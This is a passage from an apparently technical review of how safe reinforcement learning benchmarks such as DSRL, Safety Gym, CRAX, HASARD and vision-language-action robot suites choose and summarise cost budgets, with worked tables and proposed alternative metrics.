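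| CDT, AntRun | 0.91 | – | 1.88 | Safe to unsafe |
| CDT, CarCircle | 0.95 | – | 2.19 | Safe to unsafe |
| CDT, BallRun | 1.16 | – | 0.45 | Unsafe to safe |

Behaviour cloning shows the effect of changing the budget most clearly because its training doesn't use a budget. On all four tasks, the original DSRL policies would already have failed at the new budgets, so the tighter budget is enough to explain why behaviour cloning now counts as unsafe. On CarGoal1, the implied episode cost also rose from about 11 to about 15. That rise must come from differences between the two sets of runs, not from the budget.

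Those differences can be large. On four of the 26 tasks, behaviour cloning's normalised cost fell under the tighter budget. On the driving task with a medium-difficulty road and sparse traffic, it fell from 3.34 to 1.74, which implies the episode cost dropped from about 57 to about 9. Zheng and colleagues also averaged 60 episodes per entry instead of 180.

CDT's results are harder to interpret because it takes the budget as an input. Setting the budget to 5 can change what the robot does, so CDT's result on BallRun may mean that it followed the stricter budget, or only that the new run went better.

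Both papers tested five methods on these 26 tasks: behaviour cloning, CDT, BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE. BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to an offline algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions, CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, and COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to satisfy the cost limit. Here, a method wins if it has the highest return among the methods that count as safe.

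| Method | Safe in DSRL | Safe at 10 and 5 | Wins in DSRL | Wins at 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CPQ | 16 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| CDT | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

The number of safe results halves, from 46 to 23. CDT goes from a clear lead to a tie with CPQ, though CPQ's eight wins all have low returns. None has a normalised return above 0.08, where 0 is the lowest return in the recordings and 1 the highest, and on the driving tasks CPQ's returns are below zero.

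### One benchmark name, two protocols

Researchers still use both protocols. Su and colleagues averaged over three budgets in 2025 when they found B2R safe on 35 of 38 tasks, and Brahmanage and Kumar did the same for their 2026 results. But *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* used budgets of 10 and 5, which it called the standard DSRL evaluation protocol, and reported that its method, FOCAL, was safe on all 26 of its tasks. The two counts therefore come from different tests, and FOCAL's had fewer tasks and much tighter budgets.

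A single table can also mix the two scales. In the FOCAL results, the mean costs of the older methods match those of Zheng and colleagues, while many of the standard deviations match DSRL's. For CPQ on CarButton1, the mean is 40.06, as in Zheng and colleagues' table, but the standard deviation is 5.71, which DSRL reports with a mean of 9.66. If the standard deviations come from DSRL, they are measured against looser budgets and probably understate how much the costs vary.

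Converting between the protocols is sometimes valid, as it is for FISOR, whose training uses no budget. Koirala and colleagues compare FISOR with other methods on six Bullet tasks with budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The returns they report for FISOR equal those Zheng and colleagues published, and the costs equal the published costs multiplied by 5/17.1, up to rounding. On DroneRun, for example, 0.55 becomes 0.16. They appear to have used the harmonic-mean conversion, although their paper doesn't describe it.

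The same paper shows how the average can hide a failure in a new method. Koirala and colleagues appear to train with one internal cost limit, 7.32, for all the test budgets. If so, the harmonic mean applies to their method too. Its penalty version averages 0.78 on BallCircle, which implies a cost of about 13, above the strictest budget. Averaging over tasks can also hide failures. In their table, CDT has an average cost of 0.93 over the six tasks but is above 1 on two of them.

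The choice of protocol can decide which method is best. At budgets of 10 and 5, FISOR wins 21 of the 26 tasks against the five older methods, CDT wins four and COptiDICE wins one. Zheng and colleagues also tested a sixth method, TREBI, which beats FISOR on one further task. If FISOR's costs are converted to the DSRL scale and its returns are compared with the DSRL results for the other five methods, FISOR is still safe on every task, but it wins only 11 and ties one. CDT wins 12, and CPQ and COptiDICE win one each.

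The reversal is plausible, since FISOR gives up return to avoid violations that a looser budget permits. On AntRun, FISOR's return is 0.45, while CDT's in DSRL is 0.72. But the comparison uses separate sets of runs that differ in more than their budgets. Four of CDT's 12 wins depend on average costs between 0.95 and 0.98, which don't show that CDT met every budget. The claim that FISOR has the highest returns among safe methods is well supported at budgets of 10 and 5, but much less so at the original DSRL budgets.

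### Better ways to condense a sweep

A benchmark can report how many tasks an algorithm passes at each budget. For behaviour cloning in DSRL, it would report 3, 9 and 20 instead of 7. These counts show where an algorithm starts to fail, and a reader interested in one budget can ignore the other two. They don't show by how much it fails, or what return it earns when it passes.

Taking the worst normalised cost over the budgets is stricter:

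$$C_{\text{worst}} = \max_i \frac{C(d_i)}{d_i}.$$

The largest normalized cost across the budgets is at most 1 only if the algorithm meets every budget, so a low cost at one budget can't offset exceeding another. For a policy that ignores the budget, this is a test against the smallest one. The maximum is more sensitive to noise than an average, so the benchmark would need more episodes and seeds. If the errors are independent, an algorithm whose true cost equals the budget at all three settings would pass all three measurements only about once in eight attempts.

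If the aim is one number that includes return, an area under a curve is possible, provided that the pass mark comes first. Let $G(d)$ be the algorithm's return at budget *d* if it meets that budget and zero if it doesn't. The summary is then

$$A = \sum_i w_i\, G(d_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where the weight $w_i$ states how much each budget matters. An operator could set it to the probability of having to work under that budget.

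Two hypothetical algorithms are tested at cost budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The first adapts to the budget, with costs of 8, 16 and 32 and returns of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. The second ignores the budget and always has a cost of 15 and a return of 0.60.

| Summary | Adapts to the budget | Ignores the budget | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL average cost | 0.80 | 0.875 | Both count as safe |
| DSRL average return | 0.40 | 0.60 | Ignores |
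| Budgets met | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Adapts |
| Worst normalised cost | 0.80 | 1.50 | Adapts |
| Area, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| Area, weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.30 | Adapts |
| Area, weights 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Ignores |

Under DSRL's rule the second algorithm wins easily, partly because of the return it earned while exceeding the strictest budget. The area measure excludes that return, but the ranking then depends on the weights. The last row's weights come from joining the three points with straight lines and measuring the area from 10 to 40, which gives the strictest budget only a sixth of the total weight. Equal weights are also a choice, so a benchmark that uses an area should state its weights and preferably show whether the winner changes under others.

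Scoring a failed budget as zero can also rank a policy that failed above one that passed. This happens with CPQ on the driving tasks, where its safe policies have normalised returns slightly below zero. Setting the failure score below the lowest return of any safe policy avoids this, but choosing how far below requires another judgement about how bad a violation is.

None of these summaries requires new training runs, because DSRL's protocol already produces a separate cost and return at each budget. Publishing these unaveraged values would let readers calculate whichever summary they need. For a method that ignores the budget, readers need only its mean episode cost and return to re-score it at 5, 10 or any other budget.

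## How benchmark designers chose their budgets

Readers can re-score a policy at 5, 10 or any other budget, but they still have to decide which budget matters, and they usually rely on the one that came with the benchmark. In work descended from Safety Gym, that budget is usually 25. It has stayed the same even as the simulators, robots, tasks and meaning of a point of cost have changed, and researchers who use it rarely give a reason.

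### Where 25 came from

Ray and colleagues introduced the cost budget of 25 in 2019. Their paper lists it among hyperparameters such as network size and batch size, and does not explain it. This fits their view that the threshold is chosen by the human designer of a system and is not part of the environment. On that view, 25 was a setting for one set of experiments, and anyone with a different purpose would pick a different number.

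*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, argues that reducing cost below a certain level adds no useful safety. By that argument, the budget should be set at that level, but it is hard to see how the level could have been found in Safety Gym. Driving through a hazard there has no physical effect, so it does no damage that could become too small to matter.

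One advantage of a constant budget in that suite is that it preserves the added difficulty of Level 2. Level 2 of each task is a more cluttered version of Level 1, and unconstrained agents incur much higher costs there, so a budget that rose with the clutter would remove some of that difficulty. A constant budget of 15 or 40 would have worked equally well.

OmniSafe then applied the same cost limit, 25.00, to Safety-Gymnasium. Its benchmark page lists this limit for all results from safe algorithms but gives no reason for it. The results cover six velocity tasks as well as the navigation tasks, so a budget first used for robots driving through circles also limited how long a humanoid could run too fast.

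CRAX also gives no reason for its cost budget of 25, which appears in its table of shared settings and in its definition of a safe policy. Tomilin and colleagues make two points that could be used to defend this choice.

One reason for CRAX's budget of 25 is comparability with earlier work. CRAX's designers trained PPO-Lagrangian on a four-legged robot with a speed limit in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, using a budget of 25 each time. Both versions settled at a return of about 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around 25, which is a useful check on the new simulator. For this test, the designers had to set CRAX's episodes to 1,000 steps, although its velocity tasks normally run for 2,000. They also warn that scores on Point Goal and Point Push are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores, because they made those tasks harder. The shared budget therefore helps with comparisons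 only on the velocity tasks, and only after the episode length is adjusted.

They also measure how far each algorithm overshoots during training as a multiple of the budget, and argue that these values are directly comparable across tasks because every task has the same budget of 25 points. Whether that holds depends on what 25 points of cost amount to on each task.

### What 25 allows on different tasks

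CRAX's episodes range from 200 to 2,000 steps, so the same budget gives a tenfold range of allowances per step.

| Task | Steps per episode | Budget per step | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Reach | 200 | 0.125 | Any part of the arm over a hazard |
| Spider Lift | 500 | 0.05 | A restricted foot on the floor |
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 0.025 | Entering or hitting a hazard |
| Point Circle | 1,000 | 0.025 | Leaving the permitted area or entering a hazard |
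| Humanoid Height | 1,000 | 0.025 | Rising above a height limit |
| Point Push | 2,000 | 0.0125 | Entering or hitting a hazard |
| Walker Pathway | 2,000 | 0.0125 | Stepping into a hazard, or falling |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 0.0125 | Exceeding a speed limit |

If each step in violation adds one point of cost, the arm can spend an eighth of its episode over a hazard and still pass, which is half a second out of four in simulated time. The humanoid can exceed its speed limit for only an eightieth of its episode, or less than four tenths of a second out of thirty. Exceeding the budget by 100% would mean violations for a quarter of the arm's episode and a fortieth of the humanoid's. CRAX's measure expresses both overshoots in the same units and gives them the same value, though they are hardly comparable in severity.

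The difference also affects training, because the algorithms that adjust a multiplier or a penalty compare costs with the budget divided by the episode length. PPO-Lagrangian therefore trains with a limit of 0.125 per step on one task and 0.0125 on another.

The cost formulas also differ between tasks. In Point Goal, the cost of being inside a round hazard rises in proportion to how close the robot is to the centre. In Walker Pathway, it rises with the square of that closeness. If both formulas have a weight of one, a robot halfway to the centre incurs 0.5 points per step in Point Goal and 0.25 in Walker Pathway, so a budget of 25 allows 50 such steps in the first task and 100 in the second. In Spider Lift, each restricted foot on the floor adds its own cost, and the number of restricted feet rises from two at the easiest level to four at the hardest, so a spider that kept all its feet down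 would use up the budget twice as fast at the hardest level as at the easiest.

A budget per episode can also favour robots that fall over. CRAX ends the episode when a walking robot loses its balance, so a robot that falls early has little time to accumulate cost. This may partly explain why FOCOPS has a mean cost of only 3.1 on the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, where its return is 228 and plain PPO's is 5,376. A limit on cost per step would remove that advantage and put tasks of different lengths on the same scale.

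### Budgets that do not bind

Plain PPO meets the budget of 25 in three of CRAX's 24 contests, so the budget has no effect on what PPO must do there. Its mean cost is 20.2 on the easiest level of Humanoid Height, and 15.0 and 21.8 on the easiest and middle levels of Walker Pathway. PPO is the official winner of two of these contests, with the highest return of any safe algorithm.

When the budget doesn't bind, these comparisons measure how well algorithms collect reward. Tomilin and colleagues report that in CRAX, no method ever exceeded the budget on the easiest levels of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, even during training. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero and should have stayed there, making the algorithm behave like PPO. Yet its return on Humanoid Height was 2,793, against 5,230 for PPO. CRPO should also have done little except pursue reward, but its return on Walker Pathway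 was 1,147, against 8,262 for PPO. Since the algorithms had hardly any constraint to handle, chance or implementation details must account for most of these gaps.

Non-binding budgets also inflate the share of tasks on which an algorithm counts as safe. PPO, which ignores cost, is safe on two of the eight easiest tasks (25%) because their budgets don't bind. PPOSauté is safe on three (38%), including the two that PPO passes.

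A cost budget binds if a policy trained without it would exceed it, which can depend on the training algorithm. On the easiest level of Humanoid Height, unconstrained SAC exceeds the budget of 25, while unconstrained PPO stays below it. SAC-Lagrangian stays within the budget there and has a return of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian in the same experiment. A budget may look slack only because the test algorithm hasn't found the risky behaviour that increases return. Designers can check this more reliably by testing more than one unconstrained algorithm, and testing again when better ones appear.

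### Reasons other than convention

Some designers explain their budgets, and their reasons fall into six kinds. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a benchmark built on the engine of the video game Doom, where an agent has to act safely using only the image on the screen. Its designers chose the default budgets by experiment "to pose a substantial challenge while allowing for some margin of error". Other designers set the budget at a fraction of the cost of a policy trained for reward alone, as SafeVLA does for robots that follow written instructions.

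| Reason | Example | What would change the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | CRAX's 25 | A new convention |
| Strictness | HASARD's defaults; the budgets of 10 and 5 that Zheng and colleagues used for FISOR | A different view of how demanding the test should be |
| Task difficulty | Larger budgets for Push and Button than for Goal | Better algorithms, or an easier task |
| Shape of the frontier | One budget from a steep part and one from a flatter part, as Spoor and colleagues recommend | A new estimate of the return-cost frontier |
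| Fraction of an unconstrained policy's cost | SafeVLA | A different unconstrained policy |
| Zero tolerance | SB-TRPO's baselines; HASARD's hard-constraint versions | Nothing |

Only zero tolerance is based on what the robot is allowed to do to its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues had safety-critical uses in mind, which is a reason for a small budget but not for 5 in particular. The other reasons are about making the test useful, and a budget chosen for those reasons may still allow a great deal of harm.

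On HASARD's easiest level, PPOPID and PPO-Lagrangian settle at a cost of about 5 on three tasks and 44 to 52 on the other three, so the budgets are presumably about 5 and 50. In Volcanic Venture, an agent loses one point of health for each time step it stands on lava, so a budget of 50 would allow about 1.4 seconds on lava in a one-minute episode. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at hostile targets, and the cost is the number of neutral bystanders it kills. A budget of 5 would allow five deaths a minute on average.

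Tomilin and colleagues explain why budgets should be adjustable with the example of self-driving cars, which cannot be perfectly safe because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are limited. The comparison fits their own tasks poorly, since they designed every HASARD environment so that an agent can always avoid cost, and zero cost is therefore achievable in principle. Their budgets allow a margin for error because current algorithms need one to learn anything useful.

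HASARD has versions with hard constraints for uses that allow no margin for error, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. In the hard-constraint version of Volcanic Venture, touching lava removes all the agent's health and ends the episode. In that of Armament Burden, where the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone, exceeding its carrying capacity brings an immediate penalty of 10. These versions make the consequences of each violation more severe instead of lowering the number allowed.

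Tomilin led the work on both benchmarks, and both papers make the same general argument about adjustable safety requirements. The CRAX paper also repeats the examples of cars and reactors. But HASARD's budgets appear to differ between tasks by a factor of ten, while CRAX uses a budget of 25 everywhere.

### Matching the budget to the difficulty of the task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, published in March 2026, provides the most direct test of a uniform budget. It studies algorithms that must infer the true costs from labels showing which of two episodes is safer. It compares its own method, PbCRL, with two others of this kind, RLSF and PPO-BT, and with PPO-Lagrangian, which is given the true costs.

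The budget is 5 for three running robots, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. According to the paper, the budgets differ because a single loose budget would make easy tasks meaningless and a single tight one would make hard tasks impossible. To test this, an appendix reports results for every method retrained with a budget of 20 on all six tasks. These are the results for the two hardest tasks, with return first and cost second.

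| Method | Push, budget 35 | Push, budget 20 | Button, budget 40 | Button, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 / 36.17 | 1.81 / 19.82 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 2.62 / 18.50 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.77 / 20.66 | 8.73 / 37.51 | 1.78 / 19.10 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 / 41.85 | 1.90 / 28.21 | 9.01 / 50.78 | 1.97 / 25.72 |
| RLSF | 1.07 / 20.05 | 0.73 / 14.42 | −2.01 / 4.26 | −2.73 / 3.37 |

The paper concludes that returns fell to near zero and that the methods became indistinguishable. PPO-Lagrangian's return did fall, by 62% on Push and 71% on Button, and a robot with a return of about 2 on these tasks achieves little. The Push results also support the second conclusion, at least for three of the methods, whose returns ranged from 3.20 to 4.77 at the looser budget and from 1.77 to 1.90 at the tighter one.

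In Button, by contrast, the tighter budget did not bring those three methods closer together. Their returns were within 0.28 of one another at a budget of 40 and within 0.84 at 20, though with five seeds and standard deviations of about 1 at the looser budget, neither gap means much. Some methods can also still be told apart, since PPO-BT is over budget in all four columns and RLSF has the lowest return in all four. But the uniform budget removed most of the achievable return, and with it most of the range in which a good method could outperform the others.

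The experiment gives less support to the claim about loose budgets. A budget of 20 is four times the usual one for the running robots, but it still constrained PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost rose from about 5 to roughly the new limit (19.5 to 20.8). The larger budget made the tasks slightly easier. PPO-Lagrangian's return rose by 7% for HalfCheetah, 6% for Humanoid and less than 1% for Walker2d. RLSF still trailed it by 12% to 17% on all three.

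OmniSafe's results at a budget of 25 are separate evidence that a uniform budget can be too tight. Excluding algorithms that cut episodes short, four algorithms meet the budget on CarButton1 and two on CarButton2, with one meeting it on both. All six of these results have negative returns, while plain PPO returns 17.5 on CarButton1 and 21.4 on CarButton2, so comparisons at this budget mostly show how badly each algorithm fails.

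Another problem with matching budgets to difficulty is that it allows the most unsafe behavior from the robots with the hardest jobs. A robot that presses buttons gets twice the budget of one that drives to a goal because its job is harder for algorithms, but that difficulty doesn't affect how much harm a collision does. Matching makes sense for comparing algorithms, since a test that they all fail is useless. But it also ties the passing mark to the state of the art, so designers who follow the principle would have to keep lowering their budgets as algorithms improve.

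### Fractions of an unconstrained policy's cost

Setting the budget as a fraction of an unconstrained policy's cost seems to make tasks equally strict. The policy used to set the budget always exceeds it, and the budget adjusts to episode length and cost units. A fixed budget guarantees neither. For example, OmniSafe's fixed budget of 25 is 45% of plain PPO's cost on one task and less than 3% on another.

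However, the fraction poorly predicts how much a budget reduces return. The last column below shows the highest return among algorithms that stayed within the budget, as a share of plain PPO's return.

| Task | PPO's mean cost | 25 as a share of that cost | Share of PPO's return still achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 55.7 | 45% | 76% |
| CarGoal2 | 194.2 | 13% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 919.2 | 2.7% | 43% |
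| Humanoid velocity | 960.4 | 2.6% | 73% |

To meet the budget, the humanoid has to eliminate 97% of PPO's cost, yet it keeps almost three quarters of PPO's return. On CarGoal2, an algorithm has to eliminate only 87% of the cost, but the best one loses three quarters of the return. A runner can stop almost all its violations just by going a little slower, while a car among many obstacles has to steer around each of them.

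Gronauer's results for Bullet-Safety-Gym show the same pattern on different tasks. He gives each environment its own limit and reports cost as a multiple of it. Unconstrained TRPO's costs range from 2.47 to 38.9 times the limit, so every limit binds. The multiples are nearly equal for a ball that gathers apples while avoiding bombs (2.47) and a drone that flies to a series of goals (2.63). Yet the best algorithm that stays within the limit earns 85% of TRPO's return with the ball and only 21% with the drone. The multiple is highest (38.9) for a four-legged robot that runs between two boundaries under a speed limit, where the best algorithm within the cost limit earns 63% of TRPO's return.

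His tasks also show why a single limit would not suit the whole suite. In the gathering tasks, a robot incurs cost only when it touches a bomb, and the costs in his learning curves are around one point per episode or lower, so a limit of 25 would never matter. In the running tasks, costs climb into the hundreds when the robot is trained without a constraint.

Setting a budget as a fraction of a baseline policy's cost also makes the budget looser when the baseline is less safe. For Humanoid Height, designers would have started from a cost of 20.2 if they had used PPO, and from a higher cost if they had used SAC. Designers who use this method should therefore publish the baseline's cost along with the percentage, so that others can calculate the budget and judge it directly.

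### Limits measured on people

Standards for industrial robots provide an example of limits set outside the benchmark. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people and may touch them. It gives maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. In 2025, ISO moved this material into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot applications.

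The pressure limits in the 2016 document come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The specification uses the 75th percentile of those pressures for each point. Its force limits come from a review of earlier research. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons when the robot presses a person against something, and twice that for a brief impact.

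These numbers also involve judgement. Someone chose the onset of pain as the criterion, and chose the 75th percentile when a lower one would have protected more people. The specification cautions that the pressure values rest on a single study. But critics can repeat the experiment, test older people or propose another percentile, and so give a reason for changing the limit, whereas no comparable experiment could show that a cost budget of 25 should have been 22.

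The ISO limits also apply to each contact separately, so a robot that presses too hard once has exceeded them, even if its other contacts are gentle. Under a cost budget, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

A benchmark could still use such measurements, most naturally in its cost function. The simulator could record a cost at every step in which a contact exceeds the limit for that part of the body. The budget would then be a limit on how often a robot may hurt someone, which would be much harder to choose casually. CRAX's velocity tasks have a similar threshold, a speed limit for each robot, but it is based on the speed that an unconstrained robot reaches. The humanoid's limit is 1.41 metres per second at the easiest level and half that at the hardest. Replacing it with a speed that is safe near people would give one of the task's two safety numbers a real-world basis. The budget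 would still need a justification, such as a tolerable number of violations per hour of operation. Measured per hour, five dead bystanders a minute in HASARD becomes 300, which is clearly not a safety requirement.

### Is it enough to separate algorithms?

Benchmark designers can reasonably defend an arbitrary budget, because its purpose is to show which algorithms handle constraints well, and nobody will deploy the simulated robots' policies. The budget has to be low enough to restrict what policies do, high enough that a good algorithm can still complete the task, and the same for every researcher. For comparing algorithms, an arbitrary budget that many researchers share is more useful than a carefully justified one that only one laboratory uses.

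This defence justifies comparing algorithms at a shared budget. If two algorithms train on PointGoal1 with a budget of 25 and one earns clearly more reward while staying within it, that algorithm handled the constraint better, whatever 25 stands for. Years of results at the same budget also let researchers check a new implementation against an old one, as the CRAX team did with its four-legged robot.

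But a budget of 25 doesn't always meet the conditions this defence depends on. It doesn't bind in three of CRAX's contests, and it allows few useful comparisons on OmniSafe's CarButton tasks. Both problems are easy to detect. Running one or two unconstrained algorithms shows whether the budget binds, and the returns of the policies that meet it show whether the task can be done within it. A designer could keep 25 wherever it passes both checks and replace it elsewhere.

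Results at one budget support claims only about that budget, even if it separates algorithms well. They don't show that one algorithm is generally better than another, because on CRAX the overall leader changes between budgets of 25 and 31. They also don't justify adding up verdicts across tasks as if they were equivalent. PPO-Lagrangian is safe in 96% of CRAX's contests, but that percentage gives equal weight to an arm allowed to spend an eighth of its time in hazards, a humanoid allowed to speed for an eightieth of its time, and a walker that had no constraint.

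These papers call a policy "safe" if its mean cost is below the budget. A reader from outside the field will take the word to mean that someone has considered the possible harm and found it acceptable. This is the claim that the defence supports least, and there is no record that anyone made such a judgement for the budget of 25.

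## Cost budgets for vision-language-action robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy controls a robot from camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines such a policy as a probability distribution over the robot's next action, given the instruction and everything the robot has observed so far. A VLA policy outputs only movements, so testers can't count refusals as they can when they send harmful requests to a chatbot. The closest it can come to refusing is to keep the robot still, and then an observer can't tell whether the policy detected a danger or failed at the task. A filter also can't remove the harm after the robot has acted. Li and colleagues give the example of a misapplied surgical tool.

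Evaluators have to run the policy, usually in simulation, and measure what it does. A cost budget could set the threshold for counting a policy as safe, as it does for simpler robots. In recent vision-language-action papers, though, the budget mostly affects training, and the results tables report other measures of safety.

### Budgets in training

SafeVLA, a training method from 2025, fine-tunes VLA policies with PPO-Lagrangian. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, puts a simulated one-armed mobile robot into furnished rooms, where it has to find or fetch objects. The hazards include tight corners, blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

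*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compares its own method with SafeVLA, using SafeVLA's training recipe on Safety-CHORES with budgets of 2.32 for navigation and 8.67 for fetching. The precision of these budgets suggests that they were set as fractions of an unconstrained policy's cost, as in SafeVLA, but the paper lists them among its training settings without giving a reason. It also gives no reason for its budgets of 3 for TurtleBot-Nav, where a small wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball, and 2 for Franka-Reach, where an arm reaches past a cylinder. The table gives the mean episode cost and then the success rate, which counts only episodes that reach the goal without any violation. VisionCBF is a filter that corrects a fixed policy's actions while the robot runs.

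| Task | Budget | Unconstrained | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 2.32 | 13.2 / 0.45 | 1.82 / 0.59 | 1.22 / 0.24 | 1.44 / 0.68 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 8.67 | 14.1 / 0.15 | 8.98 / 0.34 | 6.34 / 0.18 | 5.50 / 0.49 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 3 | 22.2 / 0.30 | 14.6 / 0.34 | 12.1 / 0.38 | 6.90 / 0.54 |
| Franka-Reach | 2 | 45.0 / 0.10 | 13.4 / 0.34 | 6.8 / 0.29 | 3.50 / 0.45 |

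Tayal and Nambi don't use the budgets as pass marks. If they did, SafeVLA would pass only on navigation, and ShieldVLA would fail on TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, though those two failures may not mean much. TurtleBot-Nav episodes last up to 100 steps in training and up to 400 in evaluation, so a training budget of 3 corresponds to about 12 in evaluation, which ShieldVLA would meet. On Franka-Reach, the training cost comes from a vision-language model that rates how dangerous each image looks, while a contact sensor records violations in evaluation, so the budget and the reported cost may be in different units.

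The budget also has less influence on ShieldVLA than on SafeVLA. ShieldVLA trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. Training optimizes only reward in states where it can and only safety in states where it can't. The budget adjusts the strength of the safety updates, but that strength never falls below a fixed minimum, so the updates continue even when the average cost is well within budget. This may be why ShieldVLA uses only about 63% of its budget on each Safety-CHORES task, while SafeVLA uses 78% on navigation and 104% on fetching.

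Tayal and Nambi trained with one budget per task, but the ranking of policies in their results still depends on the budget. They tested a simpler version of ShieldVLA whose cost signal records only whether the robot has collided, instead of the standard version's graded danger ratings. On Franka-Reach, the simpler version has a cost of 1.20 and a success rate of 0.25, against 3.50 and 0.45 for the standard one. Only the simpler version meets the task's budget of 2, but at 3.5 or above both do, and the standard version wins because it succeeds more often. On the fetching task, the simpler version has the higher cost (7.14 against 5.50) and the higher success rate (0.60 against 0.49). It wins at the task's budget of 8.67, which both versions meet, but only the standard version would meet a budget of 6.

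A VLA policy acts on images, so a change of colour can also change whether it counts as safe. When Tayal and Nambi altered the colours in the rendered scenes without moving anything, SafeVLA's navigation cost rose from 1.82 to 3.42, above its budget of 2.32. New lighting raised the cost from 1.82 to 2.33, just over the budget.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies its budget to imagined episodes. A video model predicts what the camera would show after each action, and another network estimates the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each step. The cost of an episode is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. An episode just meets that budget if its 16 riskiest steps each have a 20% chance of contact. It also just meets the budget if contact is certain in three steps and the next 13 highest probabilities average about 1.5%.

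The policy that SafeDojo selected had an average imagined cost of 0.101, half the budget. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the policy would satisfy a cost constraint in deployment. In a physics simulator, the policy touched an obstacle in about 27% of episodes, even when the obstacles were in the kinds of positions it had trained on.

The paper reports no other budgets, but it varies the starting value of the multiplier. On one task, the rate of collision-free success was 58% with a starting value of 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and at a cost of 0.101 the multiplier falls by 0.005 per update, so the result depends on the multiplier's starting value as well as on the budget.

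### Success with zero violations

ShieldVLA and SafeDojo both report a safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a violation. This metric applies a budget of zero to each episode separately, whereas under the mean-cost rule with *d* = 0, a single unsafe episode would make the whole policy fail.

A low mean cost says little about how many episodes are free of violations. If each unsafe step costs 1, then

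$$\Pr(C \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[C],$$

where *C* is the episode cost. A mean cost of 0.1 guarantees that at most 10% of episodes are unsafe, but a mean above 1 guarantees nothing. With a mean of 2.32, every episode could contain two or three unsafe steps, or one episode in a hundred could contain 232.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of measure. Its benchmark has 66 scenarios with hazards such as hot surfaces, fragile objects and a second arm working nearby. For each hazard, the simulator calculates a margin *q*, such as the distance to a hot surface minus the smallest safe distance. A negative margin is a violation. A margin between zero and a warning level ε is allowed but adds a cost that grows as the margin shrinks. If the smallest safe distance were 10 cm and the warning level 5 cm, an arm 12 cm from a hot pan would incur cost without a violation.

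"Safe" in this benchmark therefore means a budget of zero violations, but not zero cost. A policy can succeed safely in every episode and still have a high mean cost if it works close to hazards without a violation. Lyu and colleagues also measure how long a robot spends at or beyond the warning level. In one episode, an arm successfully lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time in at least one such region.

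Their main comparison covers four policies. OpenVLA-oft builds on a pretrained vision-language model, RDT and DP generate actions by diffusion, and ACT imitates demonstrations.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Mean cost (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
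| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

The four policies rank in the same order by mean cost and by safe success, so no budget on mean cost could reverse that ranking.

A zero-violation rule removes the need to choose a budget, but someone still has to decide what counts as a violation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) handles this more carefully than most. It adds safety checks to two existing manipulation benchmarks and requires each threshold to come from a safety standard, a physical reference, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark, never from the behaviour of the policies under test. Its limits include 200 newtons of contact force (from ISO/TS 15066), a tilt of 15 degrees for a carried object, and 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot should leave alone. The force limit is only a stand-in, since the ISO document covers contact with people and the simulated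 scenes contain no people.

On the tabletop benchmark, fifteen policies complete more than 90% of their tasks, yet each breaks at least one limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. Tighter or looser limits would change those percentages, much as a different budget changes a mean-cost verdict. The zero-violation rule also treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. To separate them, Fan and colleagues score each episode by its worst violation, from 0 at the limit to 1 at a more severe level (400 newtons for contact force). The 201-newton contact scores 0.005, and the 500-newton contact scores 1.

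### How a tight budget can reward inactivity

A robot that stands still in an empty room incurs no cost, so any policy can meet a mean-cost budget by doing its job less often. Suppose a policy has a mean cost of 20 and succeeds in 60% of episodes, and the budget is 5. If the robot stands still in three quarters of the episodes, its mean cost falls to 5, which meets the budget, and its success rate falls to 15%. It is just as dangerous as before when it does move. In general, a policy whose mean cost *C* is above the budget *d* can pass by acting in only a fraction *d/C* of episodes.

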